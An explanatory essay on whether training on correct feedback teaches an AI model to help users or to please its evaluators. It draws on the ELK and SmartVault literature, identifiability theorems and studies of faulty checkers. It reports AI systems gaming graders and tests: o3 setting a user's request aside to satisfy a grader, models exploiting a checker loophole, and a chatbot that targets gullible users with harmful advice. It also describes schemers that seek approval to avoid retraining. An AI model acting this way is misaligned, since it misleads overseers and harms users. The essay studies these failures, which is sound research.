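# Whether feedback from a never-mistaken evaluator teaches an AI to help or to please

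## The two motives and how feedback training could produce either

Developers train AI models such as chatbots and coding assistants largely on feedback. The model produces an answer, an evaluator scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator can be a person, an automatic test, or a second model trained to predict people's ratings (a reward model).

High scores don't show whether a model has learned to help or to please. Suppose the evaluator approves of exactly the answers that help the user. An assistant that tries to be helpful will score well, but so will one that works out what the evaluator wants to see and provides it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have worried about this for years. The problem is most puzzling when the evaluator has made no mistakes, because nobody can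 point to a mistaken score that taught the model the wrong thing.

### How training on feedback works

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2021 guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*, describes training as a loop. Developers give the model an example of the task and score its output with a number called the reward. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. The loop runs millions or billions of times.

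The word "reward" is slightly misleading, because it suggests a treat that the model receives and enjoys. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compares training to telling a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog was ever given a treat. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, compares reward to a chisel that shapes the model. Rewarding a robot for putting away trash strengthens its routines for recognising trash and picking it up, but the robot does not necessarily come to value reward.

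Both writers argue that a model trained with reward need not want reward, and they are right. But their accounts don't make helping the default either. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) describe training as increasing the influence of whatever computations inside the model led to the high-scoring action. Those could be computations that track the user's needs or ones that predict the evaluator's verdict, because the score depends only on the output and not on the reason behind it.

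However, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and because this reasoning is part of the output, training can strengthen it along with the answer. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) had a model solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They threw out the solutions that cheated and trained models on the rest, with the prompt removed. OpenAI's GPT-4o cheated more after this training, although the final answers it had learned from were honest. In the training data, 32% of the written reasoning stated an intention to pass the tests, which probably explains some of the effect. Still, the training acted on text, and the score does not apply to reasons the model leaves unwritten. A commenter on the study pointed out that strengthening written reasoning is different from strengthening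 the computation that produced it, since some other computation might produce the same words more easily.

### The code-checking assistant

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with the example of an assistant that says whether code is correct. A human engineer gives the assistant a high score when its verdict matches her own. All the code in training is simple enough for her to judge correctly.

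One piece of training code might be a function that should return the largest number in a list but skips the last entry. The engineer notices the mistake. An assistant that reports what it found in the code and an assistant that predicts what the engineer will say both answer "incorrect". The two assistants also give the same answer as each other on every other piece of code in the training distribution, the range of situations from which the training cases come.

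Later the developers use the assistant on harder code. Some of it contains subtle flaws, perhaps planted by an adversary, that the engineer would miss. When the assistant finds such a flaw, it answers "incorrect" if it reports what it found, but "correct" if it predicts what the engineer would say. As Friedl and colleagues note, correct labels don't determine which of these two policies the model learns, because both fit the training evidence equally well.

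The two assistants behave differently only when they know something the engineer doesn't. If the assistant also misses the flaw, it will answer "correct" under either policy, so a wrong verdict on hard code doesn't by itself show that the assistant was trying to please the engineer. Friedl and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the facts, from an honest one, which matches what the model considers most probable. Even a well-meaning assistant can guarantee only that its answers are honest.

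### What a motive is

An output is helpful if it serves the person who needs it, whatever the evaluator thinks of it. Approval is the score the evaluator gives, or would give, the output. In the code-checking case, the helpful answer is the assistant's best judgement of the code, and the answer that gets approval is the one that agrees with the engineer.

A model has a *helping motive* to the extent that it tends to choose the output it expects to be helpful, and a *pleasing motive* to the extent that it tends to choose the output it expects the evaluator to approve. As long as the available outputs rank the same by helpfulness as by approval, a competent model makes the same choice with either motive. The motives differ in what the model would choose if the rankings differed.

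The two motives sometimes lead to visibly different behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reproduces a transcript from a version of OpenAI's model o3, saved partway through a training run that included no safety training. The user had asked for an odd number, but a block of data alongside the request indicated that the grader (the paper's word for an automated evaluator) was rewarding even numbers. The model explicitly set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. The researchers picked this transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show what acting on the pleasing motive looks like when the two conflict.

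None of this requires the model to feel anything, be conscious, or contain a part that an engineer could label "desire". Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern in the model that "votes for actions" it believes will lead to some result. They present this as a description of inputs and outputs that helps with prediction, and don't claim that the network contains mechanisms shaped like beliefs or motivations. Their definition is broad enough to include a tendency to close every open bracket in code. A reader who dislikes the word "motive" can substitute "what the choice of output depends on" without changing the argument.

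Højmark and colleagues take the same approach to reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, so it depends on what the model would have done if it had believed the grader rewarded something else. A model can therefore earn high scores without seeking them. An assistant that has learned to check code well, without representing the engineer at all, is not reward-seeking, however much she approves of it.

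The definition also allows for mixtures. A model may go by the user's satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. Helping and pleasing are also not the only possible motives. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a "kludge", a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn full marks in training. For example, a code checker might have learned one habit for loops that stop too early and another for missing error handling, with no general motive behind them. Ruling out the pleasing motive therefore does not show that the model has learned to help.

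### Pleasing for its own sake, and pleasing for something else

Højmark and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward-seeking model. A *terminal* reward-seeker values approval for its own sake. An *instrumental* reward-seeker pursues approval to protect or advance some other goal. For instance, it might expect that low scores would lead its developers to retrain it and so change that goal.

Their definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both, because the two behave alike under supervision. The code-checking assistant agrees with the engineer either way. The difference matters once approval stops being useful. Without the engineer, an assistant that sought her approval for its own sake can no longer get what it wanted, so its behaviour becomes hard to predict. An assistant that sought her approval as a means has no reason to keep seeking it, but it still has its other goal.

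Which of the two is more likely to emerge from training is disputed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* observes that the instrumental version requires an extra step of reasoning, roughly "seek approval only while it serves my long-term goal". If that step never changes what the model does in training, it might disappear, leaving a model that seeks approval for its own sake. This is a conjecture about how networks economise, not an argument against the pleasing motive itself.

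### Where the question came from

The current form of the question dates largely from June 2021, when Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considered an AI that does some job, such as making money, and also answers questions about what is happening in the world. Its developers train the question-answering only on questions that people can answer reliably. They hope the AI will follow what Christiano called the *intended policy*, which is to answer honestly and to the best of its ability. The worrying alternative is the *instrumental policy*, in which the AI answers well only because doing so scores well in training, for example by predicting what a human would say. Despite its name, this policy includes models that care about the score for its own sake.

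Later that year Cotra presented the most popular version of the problem. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or references and must choose based on an interview or a work trial. Some applicants are *saints*, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are *sycophants*, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short run or satisfies the letter of the instructions, or *schemers*, who want access to the company for their own purposes. All three types can do well in the trial. In the terms used above, saints have the helping motive, sycophants pursue approval as an end, and schemers pursue it as a means.

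The child is a poor judge, though, and most of Cotra's examples depend on the evaluator judging poorly. In one, a financial adviser model puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful to the people scoring it. A reader asked in the comments whether sycophants come from flawed scoring, or whether sound scoring could also produce them if seeking approval was easier for training to find. Cotra replied that she had been imagining flawed scoring. Only the second possibility applies to a never-mistaken evaluator.

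*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) examines that possibility through a scenario in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. People watch the vault through a camera, and a component called the reporter answers their questions. A *direct translator* reports what the AI has worked out about the vault, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond but makes the camera still show it, only the direct translator reveals the theft.

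### Why the never-mistaken evaluator is the hard case

If the engineer wrongly believes that a certain harmless shortcut in code is a bug, she will mark the assistant down whenever it calls such code correct. An assistant that reports its own judgement will then lose points on every piece of code with the shortcut. Training will push it towards predicting her verdict instead, because that loses no points. Scott Alexander (2022) argues in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* that once even a single wrong label is in the data, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the answers marked right, while "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" does.

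One wrong label is probably too few to make a model simulate the evaluator, at least if it is a random slip. If the engineer occasionally clicks the wrong button, predicting her beliefs about the code doesn't help predict the misclicks. Friedl and colleagues give a more careful condition, which is that the evaluator's mistakes in training are learnable, meaning they follow a pattern the model can pick up. Every model that is fully capable by the training score then ends up simulating the evaluator.

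This problem is serious, and common with human evaluators, but it is the easier of the two to think about. It arises because the scores favour the wrong motive. Better evaluation reduces it, and a more expert engineer could in principle find the bad scores in the training record and correct them.

Christiano and colleagues note that when the evaluator has never been wrong, the direct translator and the human simulator behave identically on the training data and so have identical loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They say it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find." Alexander writes that the machine will decide for inscrutable reasons or "just flip a coin", but the coin flip goes further than the argument does, because identical loss does not make the two equally likely. Cotra gives the example of an invented type of object, the "thneeb". If every thneeb in the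 training pictures has the same shape and is also red, both shape and colour fit the labels perfectly. Most people would go by shape, but she reports that a neural network would likely go by colour, and nothing in the pictures would show that it was wrong.

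## Why correct feedback scores both motives equally

An evaluator who makes no mistakes leaves a model as free to learn either helping or pleasing as the thneeb pictures leave it to go by shape or by colour. The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. Feedback training changes a model only through the scores its outputs receive.
2. A score depends on the situation and the output, not on the motive behind the output.
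3. In every training situation, approval and helpfulness rank the available outputs identically.
4. The model is competent. With a helping motive it finds the most helpful output, and with a pleasing motive it finds the output the evaluator most approves of.
5. So, by 3 and 4, the model earns the same score in every training situation whichever motive it has.
6. So, by 1, 2 and 5, the scores can't explain why training would produce one motive rather than the other.

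Premise 3 is a precise version of "the feedback was always right". If the engineer is always right, an assistant can predict her verdict by checking the code itself, so pleasing her during training takes no skill beyond those needed to help. This supports premise 4, which may look shakier because predicting an engineer's verdicts is usually a different skill from checking code, and an assistant that was bad at it would lose points by trying to please her.

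*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rules. It compares an AI agent that always obeys a rule with one that obeys only where someone would notice a violation. Training penalises neither agent, because it penalises only detected violations. The paper describes this with a term from statistics. A quantity is *identified* if different values of it would produce different data, and no amount of data will reveal a quantity that isn't identified. Under the premises above, the training record does not identify the motive.

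Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) write in *Norms at a Price* that the training objective gives the same value to any two policies that behave alike on the training data, and that "every update computed from such data coincides". The claim about the value is right, but the one about updates is too strong. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how changing it would alter the score, so two networks that give the same answers through different weights will generally receive different adjustments. Training could therefore still drift towards one motive despite the equal scores, but the cause would be the method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

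### Ten thousand training cases

Suppose the code-checking assistant trains on 10,000 pieces of code and earns a point each time its verdict matches the engineer's. The numbers here are invented. Suppose also that the assistant can judge every piece correctly and has learned any patterns in the engineer's verdicts.

| Engineer's mistakes | Score with a helping motive | Score with a pleasing motive |
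|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100, all following a pattern | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 100, at random | 9,900 | 9,900 |

An engineer's patterned mistakes might come from marking down a harmless shortcut because they take it for a bug, and their random mistakes might be misclicks. Only the patterned mistakes give an AI that tries to please an advantage over one that tries to help.

In this table, the helping assistant never scores higher than the pleasing one. The points measure approval, so no model can outscore one that predicts approval perfectly. A better engineer can raise the helping assistant's score to match the pleasing assistant's, but not to exceed it. More data of the same kind doesn't change this, since with a million pieces of code and no mistakes in the feedback, both assistants score a million points.

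The 100-point gap in the middle row also doesn't determine which motive the AI learns. If the training method favours honest answers for some other reason, that preference can outweigh a few bad labels. Christiano and colleagues expect such a margin of error. They reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach an AI to answer honestly, training could tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000. This is partly why they set bad labels aside and concentrated on cases where both motives score equally. They saw several promising ways to reduce or tolerate errors, but thought that even with every error removed, they might still get a model that predicts people's answers.

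### What a perfect record does to the odds

Someone inspecting the finished assistant has the training record and wants to infer the motive. The usual way to weigh evidence of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats at length, is to compare how likely each hypothesis makes it. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence* gives the rule for two rival hypotheses, which is a form of Bayes' theorem. Applied to the two motives, it reads:

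Pr(helping | record) / Pr(pleasing | record) = (Pr(helping) / Pr(pleasing)) × (Pr(record | helping) / Pr(record | pleasing))

The left side is the odds between the motives after seeing the record. The first bracket on the right is the odds before seeing it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. If the two motives lead to the same verdict on every piece of code, they make the record equally likely and the ratio is 1. Each case then multiplies the odds by 1, so an observer who began at 3 to 1 in favour of helping is still at 3 to 1 after 10,000 cases.

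A perfect record is evidence for helping over some other hypotheses, such as carelessness, but not over pleasing. Suppose an observer starts by giving 30% to helping, 10% to pleasing and 60% to a careless assistant that judges each piece correctly 99% of the time (again, invented numbers). The chance that the careless assistant gets all 10,000 right is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a perfect record all but eliminates it. Helping rises from 30% to 75% and pleasing from 10% to 25%, so the odds between them are still 3 to 1. The observer has good reason to be more confident that the assistant is helpful, but all the extra confidence comes from ruling out carelessness.

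Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls two hypotheses θ and θ′ about a model behaviourally equivalent under a test if P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that the test could produce. No analysis of the results can then tell the two hypotheses apart. Santos-Grueiro still sees a use for behavioural tests, since they expose violations and show how a model behaves within the range they cover.

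Learning that the engineer was always right is also informative. If she had made the 100 patterned mistakes, an assistant that reported its own correct judgement could not have scored 10,000, and the likelihood ratio would have been zero. Because her feedback was correct, that score is consistent with helping. How likely helping is then depends on the odds before seeing the record, which have to come from knowledge of how training works or of what the model was like beforehand.

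### The diamond in the vault

The code checker is a single model, so it is hard to distinguish what it "knows" from what it answers. In the diamond scenario, which Christiano and colleagues call the SmartVault, the knowledge and the answers come from different parts of the system.

The SmartVault searches through possible sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted outcome looks best to people. The predictions come from a model that takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so a person watching the forecast video can't tell whether the actions protect the diamond or replace it with a fake.

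To forecast the video correctly, though, the predictor must calculate what will happen in the room. The developers therefore add the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on scenes in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can follow everything. The weaker AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices.

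Christiano and colleagues then compare two reporters that training might produce. They suppose that the predictor and the person each model the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's might have a single variable for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The first reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's net and reports its location in the person's terms. The second, the human simulator, uses only the video and the list of actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

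Both reporters answer "no" if a robber in a training scene walks out with the diamond in plain view, and "yes" if he gives up and leaves without it. They disagree only about plans that would fool a person, such as swapping the diamond for a perfect fake, and the training scenes contain no such plans.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because people produced the labels by watching the videos. The human simulator copies that process, while the direct translator uses a different one that happens to give the same results.

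### Whether a human simulator wants to please anyone

The post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge") objects to describing the human simulator as a people-pleaser. According to the post, the simulator isn't trying to look good. It reasons for itself, roughly as a person would, and reaches the same answers. It isn't capable enough to answer hard questions because it learned only from questions that people can answer. The direct translator does better because it can look up the answer in the predictor. The post also asks why a model trained on perfect labels would learn the extra step of predicting what people think when it could work out the answer directly.

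The objection is right about a reporter that reasons like a person and mistakenly concludes that the diamond is safe. That reporter didn't choose its answer to win the evaluator's approval, so it has no motive to please. A wrong answer about the vault therefore doesn't prove a motive to please, just as a wrong verdict on hard code didn't.

This objection doesn't help anyone infer a helping motive from correct feedback. A reporter that reasons like a person also earns full marks in training, so the objection only adds another candidate that the feedback can't rule out. That candidate can also do harm, because it tells the owner that the diamond is safe when another part of the same system has already worked out that it is gone. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as the relevant kind of failure only if the model knows better. By "the model" they mean the whole system, including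 the predictor, so this answer meets that condition.

The objection also doesn't show that every human simulator is innocent in this way. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault scenario, describes the simulator as doing inference "in the human's model". That could mean that the reporter thinks as a person does, or that it models the person to predict their answers. Suppose a new evaluator takes over who is known to distrust any video that flickers. A reporter that predicts its evaluator would start answering "no" whenever the video flickers, while one that merely thinks like the old evaluator would carry on as before.

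The extra step may well make pleasing harder to learn, which could lead training to favour one of the tied candidates. That effect would have to come from the training method's inductive bias, since the labels fit all the candidates equally well.

### The theorems

Friedl and colleagues prove a version of the argument for honest answers. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables that affect one another. One node is the AI's decision and another is its utility, the quantity that training rewards. In the code-checking case, Y is whether the code is correct, X is everything the assistant can see, D is the assistant's answer and E is the engineer's verdict. A distribution, σ, is a particular mix of situations, and S is the set of distributions used in training. An agent is *robustly capable* on S if, for every σ in S, its policy has the highest possible expected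 utility.

Their central definition is *goal-environment ambiguity*. Training is ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if for every σ in S:

the policies that maximise expected U = the policies that maximise expected Ũ

The two functions *substantially diverge* if there is some distribution on which every policy that is best by Ũ does very badly by U.

**Lemma 1.** Suppose training may output any agent that is robustly capable on S as measured by the utility U, and suppose training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent utility Ũ. Then training may output an agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions and does very badly there as measured by U.

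The proof constructs the unwanted agent by choosing one whose policy is best under Ũ on every distribution, inside and outside training. Ambiguity guarantees that this policy is also best under U on each σ in S, so the agent counts as robustly capable and training may output it. On some distribution, however, the best policies under Ũ do very badly under U. That distribution must lie outside S, because U and Ũ have the same best policies inside S. On that distribution, the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal.

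The two theorems apply this framework to an evaluator. The assistant earns a utility of 1 if its answer matches her verdict (D = E) and 0 otherwise. She makes a *learnable mistake* if, for some σ in S and some question:

the y that maximises Pr(E = y | X) ≠ the y that maximises Pr(Y = y | X)

In words, given what the assistant can see, the best guess about her verdict differs from the best guess about the truth.

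**Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator.

Where the two guesses differ, only the guess about her verdict maximises expected utility, so a robustly capable agent must give it. Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem by two of them, Richens and Everitt, to show that the agent doesn't believe what it says. Under certain conditions, an agent that performs well enough across many changes to its environment must have an accurate model of that environment. The agent therefore knows the right answer even when it gives its guess about her verdict instead.

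The use of "every" depends largely on how capability is defined. An assistant that reports its own judgement and scores 9,900 out of 10,000 doesn't count as robustly capable, however good it is at checking code, because a higher score was possible. Real training often ends before reaching the best possible score, so it could produce an honest assistant.

**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes on S but makes some on a distribution outside S. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, it may output an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

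Let U be 1 when the assistant gives the most probable truth and 0 otherwise, and let Ũ be 1 when D = E and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator never errs in training, the most probable truth and her most probable verdict are always the same answer. The same policies then maximise U and Ũ, so training is ambiguous between them. Outside training, the two answers differ in at least one case, where an answer that scores 1 under one function scores 0 under the other. The conclusion then follows from Lemma 1.

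The last step doesn't quite follow, because one case with different answers makes only a small difference to expected utility if such cases are rare. The difference is substantial if the new situations contain many of them, as they would if an adversary kept submitting code with the flaws the engineer misses.

### From honest answers to helpful ones

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 are about reporting facts, but much of what people want from an AI model is useful work, such as a repaired program or a travel plan. There may be no single true answer to compare that work with.

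Lemma 1 also covers these requests, because it isn't stated in terms of truth or belief. Let U be the helpfulness of an output in a given situation and Ũ the evaluator's approval of it. If U and Ũ rank the available outputs identically in every training situation, the most helpful output is also the most approved one, so the same policies are best by both and training is ambiguous. If the most approved output in some new situation is much less helpful than another, U and Ũ also substantially diverge. An indifferent training method may then produce a model that pursues approval.

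For example, an assistant might learn to repair programs small enough for an engineer to run and read in full. She always approves the repair that works. In a much larger program, one repair might remove the fault and another only suppress the error message. If she can't tell them apart and the second looks tidier, a helping motive leads to the first repair and a pleasing motive leads to the second.

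Even if helpfulness and approval rank outputs identically in every situation, they can lead to different choices when the model can't tell which situation it is in. Suppose a user asks a model to fix "the bug", and there are two she is equally likely to mean. Fixing bug A is worth 10 to her if she means A, fixing bug B is worth 1 if she means B, and fixing the wrong one is worth nothing. Suppose the evaluator also prefers the right fix in each case, but gives 1 point for correctly fixing A and 10 for correctly fixing B. The rankings agree, but fixing A is the better choice for helping her, with an expected value of 5 against 0.5, while fixing B is the better choice for gaining approval.

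The lemma therefore holds only if approval and helpfulness agree when averaged over what the model doesn't know, given the information it has. Otherwise training would favour pleasing even though the evaluator never preferred the wrong output.

### How much the result establishes

By Theorem 5.2, training "may" produce a model that simulates the evaluator. The theorem concerns what developers can be certain of and gives no probability, so it is compatible with this happening in one run in a million or in nearly all of them. The "may" comes from the assumptions. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if it may output either "for all the developers know".

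Even when correct feedback scores both motives equally, the training algorithm may favour one. A training run with fixed data, starting weights and random choices produces one particular model, and somebody who understood neural networks well enough might predict which. Developers can also try to influence which motive the algorithm favours, for instance by penalising complexity or computation. The theorem shows that correct feedback on behaviour can't guarantee honesty without some addition of this kind.

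Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, so a sceptic could say that this is true of all learning from examples. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly "unless the year is 2022, in which case say 'banana'". If trained before 2022, it would also have had a perfect record. Machine learning works despite such rules, and Christiano and colleagues set them aside because they expect ordinary techniques for discouraging needlessly complex solutions to deal with them.

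Equal scores alone are weak grounds for worry. Pleasing is a more serious alternative to helping than the banana rule is, because it needs no arbitrary exception. The rule "give the answer the evaluator would approve of" covers every case and describes where the scores came from. This makes it plausible that the AI learns to please, but doesn't show that this is more likely than learning to help.

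The theorem also holds only if the evaluator errs somewhere outside training. If she were right about everything, a model that predicted her perfectly would give the best answer everywhere, and its motive would make no difference to its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues similarly say that reward-seeking would pose no risk if it generalised as developers intended. They expect that generalisation to fail where oversight is absent or flawed, or can no longer influence the model. The theorem does not cover absent oversight, because it assumes that there is always an evaluator to predict.

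Finally, the tie holds only for this feedback. Baum and colleagues consider two agents that no further scoring could separate, because the agents differ only where nobody registers a violation, and scoring those cases would require somebody to register it. Helping and pleasing are easier to separate. For example, the engineer may miss a flaw that a colleague planted. Scores based on the colleague's knowledge of the flaw would favour an assistant that reports it over one that predicts the engineer's judgement, although the assistant might then learn to predict the colleague's.

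## Checking that approval and helpfulness really agree in training

A motive to help and a motive to please earn equal scores in training only if the feedback is always right. Developers who claim this usually have too little evidence to show it. For example, they may have rechecked a few thousand scores and found no mistakes. A flaw that the check missed could still let the motive to please outscore the motive to help.

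### Outputs the model never tried

Suppose the engineer would approve any repair that comes with a report saying all the tests passed, even if the report is made up. If the assistant never makes one up, every verdict in her record is correct. But her approval and helpfulness still don't agree, because the assistant could have made up a report, and she would have ranked it too high.

Such an output can appear at any point in training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an automatic checker with a planted flaw of this kind. The checker marked answers accurately, except that it also approved anything containing the word "python". The models learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound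 checker, according to *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. Egashira and colleagues found that this collapse can happen even if the checker wrongly approves very few answers at the start, so rechecking the early scores might have revealed almost no errors.

Anyone who wants to call an evaluator perfect therefore has to search for outputs that would fool it, and the result depends on how hard they search. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks scored by automatic tests. The attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt per task, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts.

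Sometimes a search will find a flaw that the model never used. This is weak evidence that the model is trying to help, since a model seeking approval would have used the flaw if it had known about it, but the model may never have come across it. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without learning some tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them.

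### Wording and format

For approval and helpfulness to agree, the evaluator must also approve equally of outputs that are equally helpful. Suppose the assistant can explain a bug in a confident or a cautious tone, and both explanations are correct and would serve the user equally well. If the engineer scores the confident one slightly higher, she hasn't ranked a worse answer above a better one. But a model that predicts her taste will still outscore one that aims only to help the user, because the second model has no reason to choose the tone she likes.

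Learned evaluators often have biases like this. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. Rephrasing the trained model's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward. In another case, a language model used as the evaluator tended to approve stock opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up being "Thought Process:".

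Automatic checkers more often err by rejecting good answers in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. This kind of error harms accuracy less. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject correct answers in one common format, the models dropped the format and eventually did about as well as under a sound checker. Still, a model could score higher by adapting to the checker than by attending only to the maths. That needn't produce a general motive to please, since a habit of avoiding one format is enough to get the higher score.

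### Errors the model can predict

Random errors, like the engineer's misclicks, don't break the tie between helping and pleasing. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right.

Gupta and Joshi give a formula for the effect of such errors. Let r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that the evaluator approves a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the chance that it rejects a right one. Then:

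average approval = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × r*

If the evaluator approves 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is the factor in brackets, which researchers call J. As long as J is above zero, a right answer is more likely to be approved than a wrong one, so giving right answers is still the best way to both help and please. The weaker signal usually slows learning, though.

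Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths benchmark, against 76% without the noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%. So an evaluator can be quite unreliable without teaching a model to give wrong answers, though these results measure only accuracy and don't reveal the model's motive.

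Errors that follow a pattern, the learnable mistakes of Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1, break the agreement between approval and helpfulness. But a model has to gain approval by exploiting them. Gupta and Joshi note that when a planted trigger word won approval only half the time, the models didn't exploit it. A model that already gets most sums right has little to gain from using such a word.

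The evaluator's errors can also change during training, because the model's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Someone who found this checker adequate at the start of training would have been wrong about it by the end.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers observe during training with an automatic checker is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers the checker approves, so someone has to judge some of the answers independently. Even then, if auditors recheck 3,000 scores drawn at random and find no mistakes, they can be only about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. In a run with a million scores, that still allows nearly 1,000 mistakes. If most of them share a pattern, the model may learn it.

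### How a small flaw changes which motives score best

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model, in which training strengthens whatever led to high scores, helps show how a few mistakes that follow a pattern affect training. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a rating from a reward model.

Suppose there are 1,000 coding tasks with ten tests each, and that 20 of the 10,000 tests are wrong because they expect the wrong output. (These numbers are invented, and I leave the reward model's rating aside.) An agent with the intended motive writes the code the user asked for and passes 9,980 tests. Three other kinds of agent can pass all 10,000:

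- A reward-seeker writes whatever passes.
- A schemer does the same, because it wants to keep its influence for some later purpose.
- A kludge has a habit of writing correct code and a second habit of matching whatever a visible test expects.

Even a gap of 20 tests in 10,000 can matter, because training doesn't spread its effect evenly across tasks. Common methods compare each answer with other answers to the same task. On the tasks with a wrong test, the answer that matches the test scores higher than the correct one, and training reinforces whatever produced it. The four agents do equally well on the other tasks, so those tasks don't counteract the effect.

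As with the engineer's 100 patterned mistakes, the gap doesn't determine which motive the agent learns. Mallen and Shlegeris compare a motive's success in training to evidence that updates a prior, so a motive that was strong before training can persist despite a small disadvantage.

If the developers correct the 20 tests before training starts, all four agents pass 10,000. The agent with the intended motive no longer scores lowest, but it only ties with the other three.

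Correcting the tests halfway through training helps less, because by then the agent may have learned to match wrong tests. Once every test is right, this habit no longer changes the agent's answers, so the scores stop rewarding it but don't penalise it. The second half of the record would be perfect, but the agent could still have the habit when it next meets a wrong test.

### When 2% of users give bad feedback

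The invented coding agent has a real counterpart in chatbots that learn from users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a few users reward harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot already trained for safety. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the top sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot.

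In the most relevant setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about problems such as drinking, gambling or anger. Most gave higher ratings to sound advice. The rest, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", gave higher ratings when the chatbot encouraged what they were already tempted to do. The chatbot also saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

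When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else normally. To illustrate this, Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbot two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. His message was the same in both versions, and only the character traits in his profile differed. The chatbot helped the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one to yell at his staff more often.

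An accuracy figure would have hidden the problem, because the feedback was right for 98% of users. But the chatbot could identify from the profile the 2% who would reward bad advice. The problem also didn't show up on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, where the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original.

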